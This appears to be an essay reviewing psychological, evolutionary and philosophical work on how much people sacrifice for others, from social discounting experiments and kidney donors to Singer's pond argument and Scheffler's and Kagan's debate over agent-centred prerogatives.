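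Even if all 94 had been American, this would be fewer than one person in three million. *Unselfish traits* gives an annual rate of 0.00000024%, but that would be less than one American a year, so the figure is probably a proportion misprinted as a percentage. Either way, the number of medals doesn't measure how many people would risk their lives, because most people never see a child in front of a moving car, and the medal committee doesn't count those who see one and don't help.

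Rand and Epstein (2014) collected published interviews with medal-winning rescuers for *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*. Participants who rated the interviews judged that nearly all the rescuers described acting on intuition rather than deliberation. If that is accurate, these rescuers never weighed their own lives against the other person's, so their actions may not show how much they would value a stranger's life after careful thought.

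Medal recipients' accounts may make rescues seem more instinctive than they are. A person who stopped to deliberate may have decided against helping, or acted too late, and so never received a medal. Rescuers may also say that they acted without thinking because it sounds modest. An instinctive reaction can also depend on earlier choices. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes Darryn Frost, one of the men who confronted a terrorist near London Bridge in 2019. Frost said that while growing up in South Africa he had taught himself to override his fear when someone else needed help. Steven Gallant, who also confronted the attacker, called his response "instinctive and selfless". He was serving a prison sentence for killing a man, so even an extreme act of courage may reveal little about how someone has treated other people before.

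People who hid Jews from the Nazis had much longer to think. In occupied Poland, the penalty for hiding a Jew was death, and the Germans often killed the helper's family as well. Some people still kept strangers in their homes for months or years. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised more than 28,000 non-Jewish rescuers across Europe. The true number must be higher, because many rescuers left no surviving witnesses, but they were still a very small share of the population.

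The sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner compared 406 rescuers with 126 people who had lived in the same countries and hadn't rescued anyone. Rescuers more often said that their parents had taught them that moral duties extend to all people. The interviews took place about forty years later, so rescuers' later explanations of their actions may have changed their memories. Most rescuers began helping because someone asked them to. Some of the people who did nothing might therefore have helped if asked, though many did turn away families who came to them for help.

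### Does everyone have a limit?

These cases show that some people will risk death for strangers, so no limit well below that applies to everyone. But the people in them may still have had limits. A kidney donor accepts a small risk of dying, and few donors later give part of their liver as well. A man who jumps into a river to save a child might not be willing to spend ten years in prison for her. Those who hid Jews for years come closest to having had no limit, but even they may have refused to take in a second family when the first had already put their own children in danger.

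Most people almost certainly have a limit to what they will bear for a stranger, though the rarity of heroes is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Kidney donation is more informative than rescue, because most healthy adults could at least ask about donating. In experiments, the same sort of people who help when the sacrifice is mild often stop when it grows. In Batson's 1983 study, sympathetic participants tended to leave when the shocks were clearly painful. No ethical experiment can go much further, so researchers can only guess how many people would accept a broken arm to save a stranger's life.

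We also can't assume that one limit covers every kind of sacrifice. Crockett's deciders gave little to charity, but they would pay more to spare a stranger a shock than their giving would suggest. Volz's results suggest that even knowing how much they would pay wouldn't tell us whether they would take a shock for the stranger.

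## Whose welfare will people pay for, and why does it depend on distance?

Researchers usually study help for strangers because they want to rule out affection and favours owed as motives. But people spend far more of their money and effort on family and friends. We therefore can't use how they treat a stranger to predict what they would give up for a sister, a neighbour or someone in a country they have never visited.

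### A list of a hundred people

The psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured this difference in *Social Discounting* (2006). They asked people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, from the closest at number 1 to someone they barely knew at number 100. Participants then made hypothetical choices between money for themselves and money for someone on the list. In *Generalizability is not optional* (2019), Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues describe a typical version. A woman repeatedly chooses between $75 for person 10 and an amount for herself, which starts at $85 and falls in $10 steps to $5. If she chooses the money for herself at $75 but the money for person 10 when her own amount falls to $65, she is willing to forgo about $70 so that person 10 gets $75.

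Jones and Rachlin found that the amounts followed a hyperbola,

v = V/(1 + kN),

where *v* is what someone would forgo so that person *N* gets $75, *V* is what she would forgo for somebody at no distance from her at all, and *k* measures how quickly the amount falls. With *V* = $75 and *k* = 0.05, she would forgo 75/1.05, or about $71, for person 1, $37.50 for person 20, and 75/6, or $12.50, for person 100.

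On this curve, the amount falls by $34 between person 1 and person 20 but by only $2.50 between person 80 and person 100. If it still halved by person 20 but fell by a constant percentage with each place on the list, it would be about $2 at person 100. So people seem to reserve most of their generosity for a small circle and treat everyone outside it much alike, while still caring about them to some degree.

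Dividing these amounts by $75 gives the weight she puts on each person's gain, which is 0.95 for person 1 and one-sixth for person 100. She would give to person 100 only if he got more than six dollars for each dollar she gave up, so she would keep everything in a standard dictator game with him. The linear giver described at the start puts a weight of 0.3 on everyone else's gain, about the same as she puts on person 47's.

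Some people give their closest friend or relative a weight above 1. They would rather this person got $75 than get $80 themselves, which is odd because they could take the $80 and hand it over. Perhaps some don't trust themselves to do that, but *Social discounting of pain* reports the same preference when people allocate pain, which nobody can hand over afterwards. So some people probably do put one other person ahead of themselves. The same study finds that people differ both in how generous they are to everybody and in how quickly their generosity falls with distance.

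### Real money and real villages

*Incentivising the Social Discounting Task* (Booysen, Moloi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give differently when the money is real. In the study, 117 students did the task with either real or imaginary payments. Giving fell with social distance, and there was only weak evidence that real payments changed the results.

Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, had 102 French and Chinese students name actual relatives and friends. The students divided sums of around 100 euros or yuan, and the experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid the student and the recipient a tenth of the amounts chosen. The Chinese students gave more to their families than the French did, but the two groups were about equally generous to people outside the family. Some earlier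 studies had found that Western students' generosity fell faster with distance than Asian students' did, one had found the reverse, and others had found no difference. Any single comparison between cultures is therefore weak evidence.

A more basic problem is that 40 of the 43 groups of participants Tiokhin and colleagues reviewed from earlier studies consisted of Americans, university students or both. They then ran an adapted version of the task, with real stakes worth between half a day's and a day's wages, with 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia. As expected, the Americans' score on an index of generosity fell with distance, from about 0.7 for the closest person to 0.4 for the twentieth. The Indonesians scored almost as high for the closest person, and their score stayed about the same for more distant people. The Bangladeshis gave little to anyone,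 however close. In all three places, people gave less to recipients who were better off than they were.

These villagers apparently cared more about who needed the money than about who was closest to them. Most of those who shared anything switched back and forth between keeping and giving in ways that are hard to make sense of, so the task may have confused them. But Tiokhin and colleagues found that villagers who switched were no more or less generous than those who didn't. A more important limitation is that the main comparison covered only each person's twenty closest contacts outside the household. In one village, these may all be neighbours the person depends on, so the result doesn't show that the villagers would treat a stranger from another region as well as a friend. It does suggest that the steep drop in generosity within a circle of friends is partly a habit of students in rich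 countries.

### Why kidney donors are different

People who have given a kidney to a stranger have a much flatter curve. In 2017, Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and their colleagues compared 21 donors with 39 other people. According to Georgetown University (2017), where they worked, the donors would sacrifice as much for person 100 as the others would for person 20. In the example above, that means $37.50 instead of $12.50. *Unselfish traits* used a larger sample and estimated that *k* for such donors was about a quarter of that for ordinary people, although the true figure could be from a tenth to two-thirds. Aid workers had flatter curves too, but the differences for marrow donors and people who had rescued someone from danger could have been due to chance.

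The donors might give more because they feel closer to strangers, or they might feel as distant from strangers as anyone else does and care about them anyway. The researchers tested this by having participants place figures on a screen to show how close they felt to relatives, friends, neighbours and strangers. Donors placed them at about the same distances as everyone else. In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) takes this as evidence against Cialdini's objection to Batson, that altruists help because they distinguish less between themselves and others. He also notes that the money was imaginary and that the donors presumably knew why the researchers had chosen them, so they may have given the answers they thought a kidney donor should give.

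### Foreigners

Any one person's list of a hundred leaves out almost everyone on Earth, and where people donate gives a rough indication of how much they care about the rest. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* puts gifts to international affairs at $33.02 billion, or about 5% of everything that American individuals, foundations and companies gave that year. Ainsworth (2025) explains in *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* that this category covers American non-profits that describe themselves as working in the field. It leaves out the money that immigrants send to relatives, and gifts to churches that run clinics abroad probably count under religion.

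Even so, 5% is low considering how much further money goes in poor countries. Suppose that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, so that an extra dollar does ten times as much good for a Malawian living on $3 a day as for an American living on $30. A donor who knew this and still preferred to help the American would be valuing the Malawian's welfare less than a tenth as much as the American's. But many donors don't know it, some doubt that the money would arrive, and few choose a charity by comparing incomes. The figure is therefore a less reliable guide to how much donors care about foreigners than to how much foreigners receive.

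Experiments can remove these complications. In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues randomly split schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, but told them they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys. The boys favoured their own group, and often gave it less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other group.

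In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results from cooperation experiments and found that people favour their own group by about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly modest. The difference was smaller in dictator games, where the recipient can't do anything in return, and when the other person didn't know which group the decision-maker belonged to. Much of this favouritism therefore probably comes from expecting one's own side to return favours, and less of it from dislike of outsiders. Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) had more than 18,000 people in 42 countries play a cooperation game with compatriots and foreigners, and found a preference for compatriots almost everywhere.

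### Animals and people not yet born

Adults put a very low weight on animals, at least when lives are at stake. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults whom to save when they couldn't save everyone. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn the adult view from those around them. The difference between children and adults would be hard to explain if concern for animals simply grew with age and understanding.

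Adults often justify their ranking by saying that humans have richer minds. Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this in 2022 by describing animals whose mental abilities equalled or exceeded those of the humans in the example. Most participants still put the humans first. They also gave more weight to individuals with more advanced minds, so mental capacity is part of the reason, but species matters separately.

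All of this is consistent with adults giving animals some weight. Someone can refuse to trade a human life for any number of pigs and still pay something to spare pigs pain, and the voters who wanted more room for hens evidently cared about them a little. About 4% of American donations in 2025 went to the environment and animals combined. Whether people give animals a small weight or none would greatly affect what an AI acting on their wishes did, because farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, and even a tiny weight multiplied by that number can change a decision.

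People value saving lives less when those lives are further in the future. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney had about 3,000 Americans choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. In their 1994 results, the typical respondent treated one life saved today as equal to about 45 saved in a hundred years, a discount of just under 4% a year. The yearly rate fell as the delay grew, much as it does with social distance. At a constant rate, one life today would be worth about 185 million lives in five hundred years.

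Many of the respondents who preferred to save lives now said that society would find other ways to save the people in the future, so their choice doesn't show that they think a death in 2125 matters less. Shane Frederick asked the question in several ways in 2003, and his respondents appeared to discount future lives heavily, slightly or not at all, depending on the wording. People probably work out how much weight to give future lives only when someone asks.

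Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014) studied behaviour instead. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than half the pool in total, it refilled for the next "generation" of five players. Otherwise, the next generation got nothing. Most players took 10 or less, their fair share of that half. But the pools ran out almost every time because a minority took much more. When the players voted on how much to take and everyone received the median amount, the pools usually survived. Most players were willing to give something up for people who could never repay them, though those people were other participants in an online study, not people born a century later.

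### Cousins, neighbours and gossip

Natural selection probably explains part of why concern depends on distance in this way. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives can spread.

Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers help their cousins. Helping costs the helper *c* expected children and gives the cousin *b* extra ones. Each child the helper loses would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so the act removes *c*/2 copies on average. The cousin carries the gene with probability *r*, and each extra child then has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so the act adds *rb*/2 copies. The gene becomes more common if the gain is larger than the loss, which gives Hamilton's rule:

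rb > c.

Four parent-child links connect two cousins through a shared grandparent. A gene has a one-in-two chance of matching across each link, or one in sixteen across all four. Cousins normally share two grandparents, so *r* is 2/16, or 1/8, and the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. If the helper loses the equivalent of half a child, the cousin has to gain the equivalent of more than four children. *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are* gives *r* as one-half for parents and siblings and one-quarter for grandparents, aunts and uncles.

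*r* measures only how much likelier a relative is than an average person to carry a given gene. A gene spreads by becoming more common than its rivals, and help doesn't make it more common if it goes to carriers and non-carriers in the same proportions as in the whole population. The fact that all humans share nearly all their DNA therefore doesn't make *r* close to 1 for everybody, as people sometimes argue it should.

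Kinship can't be the whole explanation, because people are clearly more generous to non-relatives than Hamilton's rule alone would predict. The rule gives an unrelated acquaintance no weight, but person 100 in the example above had a weight of one-sixth, which is more than the rule gives a cousin. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, because the example is about money and the rule is about children. The evidence on relatives is also mixed. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese students gave more to family than French students did, while in Tiokhin's study relatedness had no clear effect of its own in any of the three countries.

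Robert Trivers showed in 1971 that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the two keep meeting. Suppose help is worth *b* to the person who receives it and takes *c* from the person who gives it, and that after each meeting there is a probability *w* of another. Two people who help each other each gain *b* − *c* per meeting, over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. Someone who never helps gains *b* at the first meeting and then nothing, because the other person stops helping him. Helping brings the larger gain if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *wb* > *c*.

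Reputation works similarly, except that a third person returns the favour. Suppose that people help anyone they don't know to be selfish. A helper again gains *b* − *c*. A selfish person gives up nothing, but gets *b* only from people who haven't heard that he is selfish. If each person has heard with probability *q*, he gets (1 − *q*)*b* on average, so he would gain more by helping if *qb* > *c*.

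| What makes helping pay | Condition | Example | Benefit must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | *rb* > *c* | A cousin, with *r* = 1/8 | 8 times the cost |
| Repeated exchange | *wb* > *c* | A neighbour, with a 90% chance of meeting again | 1.1 times the cost |
| Reputation | *qb* > *c* | A stranger, when one person in four would hear about it | 4 times the cost |

Relatedness, the chance of meeting again and the chance that others will hear about the help all tend to be lower for people further away, so any of them could produce a curve like Jones and Rachlin's. They also help explain why people do little for foreigners and farm animals, who can't easily return a favour or damage anyone's reputation. But the conditions for exchange and reputation show only that helpers do well among other helpers. One person willing to return favours in a population where nobody else does loses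 *c* and gets nothing back, so something else, perhaps kinship, must explain how such cooperation began.

Hamilton's rule provides no general reason to care less about later generations of descendants. If each couple has two children who survive and have families of their own, a person has two children with *r* = 1/2, four grandchildren with *r* = 1/4 and eight great-grandchildren with *r* = 1/8, so *r* adds up to 1 in each generation. But our ancestors could do very little for their great-great-grandchildren except by looking after their own children, and selection can't favour a separate concern for distant descendants if it never affects them.

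Concern for reputation may even discourage people from caring about everyone equally. In the four studies of *Biased Benevolence*, participants judged it less acceptable to help distant people when this meant not helping someone closer, even if the distant people would benefit more. They also thought it reflected badly on the helper's relationship with the closer person. This fear may be exaggerated. In a study of kidney donors, the friend or relative closest to each donor did not report a worse relationship (*Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*). But if most people expect impartial altruists to be poor friends, they still have a reason not to become impartial themselves.

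### Strong reciprocity

These theories don't easily explain why people give anonymously to someone they will never meet again. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue in *A Cooperative Species* (2011) that many people are "strong reciprocators", meaning that they cooperate with others who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when they can't expect to gain from either.

The best-known evidence is an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Students in groups of four could put money into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. In one version, after seeing what everyone had contributed, students could pay one unit to take three from another member. Of these students, 84% did so at least once, mostly to people who had contributed little. Contributions rose in this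 version and fell in the version without punishment. Because students never met the same partners twice, those who punished paid for an improvement that benefited only the offender's future partners.

Bowles and Gintis explain this partly by competition between groups. Suppose everyone has a reproductive success of 10, minus 1 if he is an altruist and plus 0.5 for each altruist in his group, himself included. In a group of ten with eight altruists, the altruists get 13 each and the egoists 14. In a group of ten with two altruists, the altruists get 10 each and the egoists 11. Egoists do better within each group, but most altruists live in the more successful group, so altruists get 124 in total and egoists 116, and altruism spreads.

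The result depends on how different the groups are. With six altruists in one group and four in the other, the same arithmetic gives altruists 116 and egoists 124, so altruism declines. Since marriage and migration make groups more alike, many biologists doubt that group competition was strong enough for altruism to spread. Bowles replies that wars between hunter-gatherer bands were frequent and deadly. He estimated in 2009 that they caused around 14% of adult deaths in the societies for which he had data. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies and found that most came from personal quarrels, not war. If Bowles is right, selection favoured both generosity towards one's own group and hostility to others, so his theory explains kindness to an unrelated neighbour much better than a donation to Malawi.

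Critics also question the behaviour that the theory is meant to explain. Francesco Guala pointed out in 2012 that anthropologists rarely see individuals in small societies make sacrifices to punish cheats. People instead gossip about cheats, laugh at them or avoid them together, which requires little sacrifice from each person. In experiments by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013), participants contributed about as much when they didn't know that anyone else would benefit as when they did, which suggests that some apparent generosity in these games comes from confusion about how to make money.

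Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) offer another explanation for kindness in one-off encounters, which is that people can rarely be certain they won't meet again. If helping takes 1 unit from someone and losing a good partner takes 10, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in ten. Evolution could then have made people generous to most of those they meet, even without competition between groups. Defenders of strong reciprocity answer that people cooperate more when an experimenter tells them a game will be repeated, so they can tell repeated encounters from one-off ones. But someone can respond to that information and still lean towards kindness, so this evidence isn't decisive.

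In *Altruism and morality* (2025), Geoffrey Hodgson objects to what Bowles and Gintis call altruism. In their theory, an altruist loses reproductive success but still maximises his own utility. Hodgson thinks that a person who helps others only when it raises his utility is serving himself, however many children he has. Gintis, however, used utility only to describe what people choose, so a man who dies to save his child can have maximised it without wanting anything for himself. Hodgson's objection would be a good one if utility meant pleasure, and he is right that a theory of this kind doesn't explain the man's motive.

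### From genes to motives

Hamilton's rule describes which genes become common. It doesn't imply that parents love their children in order to spread their genes. Piccinini and Schulz point out that an animal can help in the right situations without any concept of fitness, and some insects probably help automatically. Adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestry, and people who use contraception knowingly have fewer children than they could. Neither would make sense if their underlying goal were to spread their genes.

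People also can't see genes, so they have to recognise relatives by other cues. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) found that people who had seen their mother care for a sibling when the sibling was a baby were more altruistic towards that sibling. Among those who hadn't, altruism increased with the number of years the siblings had lived together as children. Cues like these also work for step-siblings and adopted siblings, so selection for helping kin can produce sincere affection for people who aren't kin, and whom someone cares about depends partly on whom she grew up with.

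In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning can extend concern much further than this. A man who wants a larger share of his village's food has to offer a reason that others could accept, such as that he is hungrier than they are, and not just that he would enjoy it. But that reason applies equally to anyone who is just as hungry, including people in the next village. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that takes people further than they intended to go. For example, humans probably evolved the ability to count because it was useful, but mathematicians have since used it to prove theorems that never helped anyone to survive.

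The analogy is imperfect because a mathematician who accepts the axioms can't consistently reject the theorem, but a mother can consistently say that everyone, herself included, should put their own children first. She could offer that general rule to people in any village. Singer would accept some partiality of this kind, since children do better with parents who love them, but he thinks it needs an impartial justification, and not everyone agrees. Someone might also accept that a foreigner's hunger is as bad as her neighbour's and still not feel moved to pay to relieve it. Hume would have expected this, since he thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

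History gives some support to Singer, because people have sometimes paid a great deal to help foreigners. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Most rich countries now spend well under 1% of theirs on foreign aid. But the campaign's most important supporters were religious Dissenters who believed slavery was corrupting Britain and wanted above all to save their own society from sin. Kaufmann and Pape don't think these Dissenters had come to see Africans as equals.

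## Is it wrong to limit what one gives up for others?

The Dissenters thought that tolerating slavery was a sin, but most people today don't think it is wrong to keep most of their income while strangers go hungry. If they are mistaken, they might realise it after thinking longer and want to give more, though moral arguments don't always change behaviour. If they are right, further thought gives them no reason to change. Researchers can't tell from a dictator game whether someone has a good justification for their limit on giving or has never questioned it.

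### The child in the pond

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) makes the best-known argument against limiting what one gives up for others. Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
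3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money, and much of what they would give up is not comparably important.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

To support the second premise, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but that is insignificant next to the child's death, so he ought to do it. He then argues that the refugees differ from the child only in ways that don't matter. People may be more likely to help someone nearby, as the studies of social discounting suggest, but this doesn't show that they ought to be. And it would still be wrong to leave the child in the water if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing.

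On this view, giving to famine relief is a duty, rather than charity that is good to do but not wrong to omit. Someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed does wrong if the money could have kept a refugee alive.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise. The third premise depends partly on whether aid works, but Singer replies that anyone who thinks famine relief only postpones starvation should pay for whatever would prevent it. Most of the philosophical dispute is therefore about the second premise.

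Singer thinks the strong form of that premise, given above, is correct. He also states a moderate form, which requires people to help only when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Both forms require saving the child, but they differ in what they require when one emergency follows another. The *Study Guide* to his article lists this repeatability among the objections to the article.

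Suppose that $5,000 saves a child's life and that a woman has $60,000 a year after tax. She gives up a holiday to make the first gift and a newer car to make the second. By the sixth she has had to leave her flat and share a house, and by the ninth she can no longer afford to visit her parents. None of this is as bad as a child's death, so under the strong form of Singer's principle she must keep giving until another gift would cause her or her dependants as much suffering as it prevented. Singer accepts that she would then live much like a refugee. He allows only practical exceptions, for example if giving so much would wear her out, so that she earned less and had less to give.

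Under the moderate form, she may stop once the next gift would mean giving up something significant, perhaps her flat. But if she gave $20 at a time, perhaps no single gift would ever require that. The moderate form therefore limits how much she must give only if she may also count what she has already given. It is also easy to evade, because she decides what is significant. In a later postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that a person could consider fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational.

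The demandingness objection is the complaint that a moral theory asks for too much. Singer replies that a conclusion can be surprising and still follow from true premises. He adds that people's ideas of what is reasonable depend on what others do. If they consider a rich man very generous for giving away 5% of his income, giving away half sounds absurd to them. The objection also covers only the burden on the giver. If she keeps money that would have saved a child, the child dies, which is a far greater burden than losing the money.

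### A life of one's own

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a more specific complaint in 1973. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he abhors. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will do the work. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's happiness, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought that this attacked George's integrity, because George would have to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce more happiness overall.

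Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, traces the problem to the requirement that people devote energy to their own projects only in proportion to the projects' value from an impersonal standpoint. By that standard, a violinist would have to stop playing whenever she could do more good with her time, which is nearly always the case when so many people live in poverty.

Preserving integrity is a good reason not to ask the violinist to give up music, but it justifies keeping much less than most people keep. Few people would lose their integrity by eating at home more often. Integrity also doesn't particularly favour self-interest, since a doctor who has devoted her life to refugees has as much integrity to lose as the violinist.

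Murphy and Driver (2007), in *The moral demands of affluence*, discuss another defence of personal projects, by the philosopher Garrett Cullity. We save people's lives largely so that they can have friendships and projects of their own. If it were wrong for the helper to pursue such things, Cullity argues, she would have no good reason to help others have them. But the two cases may differ. A refugee who spends an evening with friends is not neglecting anyone she could afford to save, so the evening could be permissible for her but wrong for a rich helper.

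### Counting one's own interests more

Scheffler proposes that people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some limit. He calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restates it with a multiplier, *M*. A person may refuse to help as long as

loss to others ≤ *M* × what helping would cost her.

Suppose a woman lives on $100 a day and can give to people living on $3 a day. There are so many of them that her gifts hardly change their average income. If doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, an extra dollar is worth 33 times as much to them as to her. As she gives, each dollar she has left becomes worth more to her, so this ratio falls, and she may stop when it reaches *M*.

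| Multiplier *M* | She may keep, per day | She must give, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $97 |
| 5 | $15 | $85 |
| 10 | $30 | $70 |
| 20 | $60 | $40 |
| 40 | $100 | $0 |

The first row is Singer's strong principle. The linear giver described at the start, who values other people's gains at 0.3 times his own, acts as if *M* were about 3.3. The woman would need a multiplier of more than 33 to justify giving nothing, so most of what rich people do could still be wrong under a permission of this kind.

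Scheffler's view differs from egoism because a person must help when the benefit to others is large enough relative to what she gives up, and she may give more than she has to. He rejects the simpler idea of reserving, say, half of one's time for doing whatever one likes, because it would make each person a perfect egoist for half the time and a perfect servant of the general good for the other half.

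However, a multiplier does not limit the total sacrifice. In the earlier kidney example, the recipient gained 32 times what the donor lost, so at *M* = 10 healthy adults would have a duty to give a kidney to a stranger. Scheffler leaves open how large the multiplier should be, and whether some sacrifices are too great for morality to require, however much others would gain.

### Kagan's objection

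Kagan points out that the permission covers harming people as well as failing to help them. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so *M* must be large enough for $10,000 of one's own money to outweigh a life. But then the permission also allows a man to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Ordinary morality avoids this with a separate rule against harming people, much as Crockett's deciders seemed to have a separate reluctance to cause shocks. Scheffler had rejected such rules, and he later modified the permission to meet the objection.

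Kagan also asks why anyone should have the permission at all. Scheffler answers that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, and that a moral theory can reasonably reflect this by freeing them from the duty always to do what is best overall. But a utilitarian can take account of it too, by counting the distress of giving up a cherished project as one of the harms. Kagan doesn't see why people's tendency to favour themselves should also make doing so permissible. If it did, people could excuse almost anything they were inclined to do.

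A good defence also has to explain why a man may keep his kidney or give it away, but must pull the child out of the pond. Thomas Nagel argued that a person's own ambitions give her reasons that other people don't share and that can outweigh the general good. Kagan asks how it can be reasonable for her to make the sacrifice if her own reasons are stronger. David Heyd held that the two kinds of reason can't be compared, which would leave her free to choose either way. But then nobody would ever have to help, even when helping was trivially easy.

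Seth Lazar has since offered two answers. *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (2019) argues that if we always had to do what was best overall, our interests would matter but we ourselves would not, and we would be mere places where value occurs. *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* (2020) argues that people own their interests and so have a say in whether those interests count for or against an act. This helps explain why the man may choose either way about his kidney. It is less clear how far these arguments go, since the drowning child also matters in his own right, and neither argument seems to determine whether *M* should be 2 or 200.

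Kagan himself sketched two possible justifications without endorsing either. One is that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and people can have them only if morality leaves them some independence. This would more easily justify spending time with one's children than buying a bigger house. The other is that morality can require only what people can be motivated to do.

### A fair share

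Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, has little sympathy with the demandingness objection, which he thinks does little more than endorse the status quo. He objects that Singer's principle is unfair to those who obey it, because they have to make up for everyone who doesn't. *Give Till It Hurts?*, which rejects this approach, quotes him asking why he should do more "just because others won't do what they ought to do". Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, therefore proposes that people should do as much good as they can, but need never give up more than they would have to if everyone did their part.

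Singer had already considered a simple version of this argument. By his figures, keeping the Bengali refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, which about 93 million people could cover by giving £5 each. If only a tenth of them give, the fund gets £46 million. On the fair-share view, those who gave £5 have still done all they had to. Singer agrees that nobody would owe more than £5 if everyone gave that much. But not everyone does, so giving another £5 would relieve suffering that nobody else will relieve.

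*Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) adds that the people in need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and that they would suffer far more than the donor. Suppose a man and a woman see two children drowning. The man walks away, and the woman saves one child and could easily save the second. She has a fair complaint against the man, and on Murphy's principle she seems to have done her share already. But few people would accept that as a reason to let the second child drown, when the child has done nothing to her.

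Murphy's principle resembles the way many people behave, since strong reciprocators also contribute when others do. The principle limits the total a person must give up, whereas Scheffler's multiplier limits how much she must give up for each unit of benefit. Murphy's principle can therefore excuse someone from a rescue that involves very little sacrifice and that Scheffler's multiplier would require.

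### Two kinds of reason

Someone could agree that morality requires her to give up a great deal and still ask whether it would be irrational to refuse. In *Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published in 1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared three ways of deciding what to do: pursuing one's own happiness, following the moral rules that common sense accepts, and promoting everyone's happiness impartially. According to Skorupski's *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Sidgwick believed that only the first and third were grounded in practical reason.

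From an impartial standpoint, one person's happiness is no more important than another's, so everyone has reason to promote the general good. But each person is also separate from everyone else and has only her own life to live, so it seems reasonable for her to be especially concerned with how it goes. Both arguments are strong, and Sidgwick could find no further principle to rank these reasons when they conflict. He saw that they would never conflict if God rewarded virtue, but he didn't think he could rely on that in ethics. In *The sanctions of utilitarianism*, Harrison describes the end of the first edition of Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* as a confession of failure.

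If Sidgwick was right, a woman can either refuse or agree to die to save five strangers without making a mistake in reasoning. That is plausible when the sacrifice is so large. But someone who lets a child drown to keep his trousers clean could give the same defence, if he really would be slightly better off. Like Heyd's view, the dualism explains why people are free to choose, but not why they are sometimes obliged to help.

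De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that the conflict between self-interest and impartiality can be settled in favour of impartiality. Natural selection would have made people think self-interest rational whether or not it was, so the fact that it seems rational is poor evidence that it is. Selection is unlikely to have favoured a belief in equal concern for strangers, so that belief more likely comes from reasoning. But selection also explains why people think pain is bad, and if that explanation discredits the belief, it isn't clear what an impartial person should want for anyone. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title, agrees that the case for egoism is more vulnerable, but takes a more sceptical position, partly because philosophers disagree.

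The two kinds of reason may also conflict less often than Sidgwick feared. Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, argues that self-interest gives people reason to develop sincere concern for others, because someone who cares only about herself has little to live for. She may start developing this concern for selfish reasons, as a person might learn to like vegetables for his health, but she benefits only if she comes to care about others for their own sake. This is a good argument for having friends and belonging to a community, but a much weaker one for living on $3 a day, since she could have plenty to live for without caring much about distant strangers.

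### Can't and won't

If the evidence shows that people are too selfish to live as Singer asks, it may seem that they have no duty to do so, because philosophers often accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. But Singer thought it would "hardly be honest" to treat people's self-interest as evidence against the duty.

Estlund (2011) points out in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that people often fail to do things they could easily do, so the fact that they won't do something doesn't show that they can't. A better version of the argument is that they can't bring themselves to do it. Southwood, in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, says it seems to be common sense that people have no duty to do what they can't bring themselves to do.

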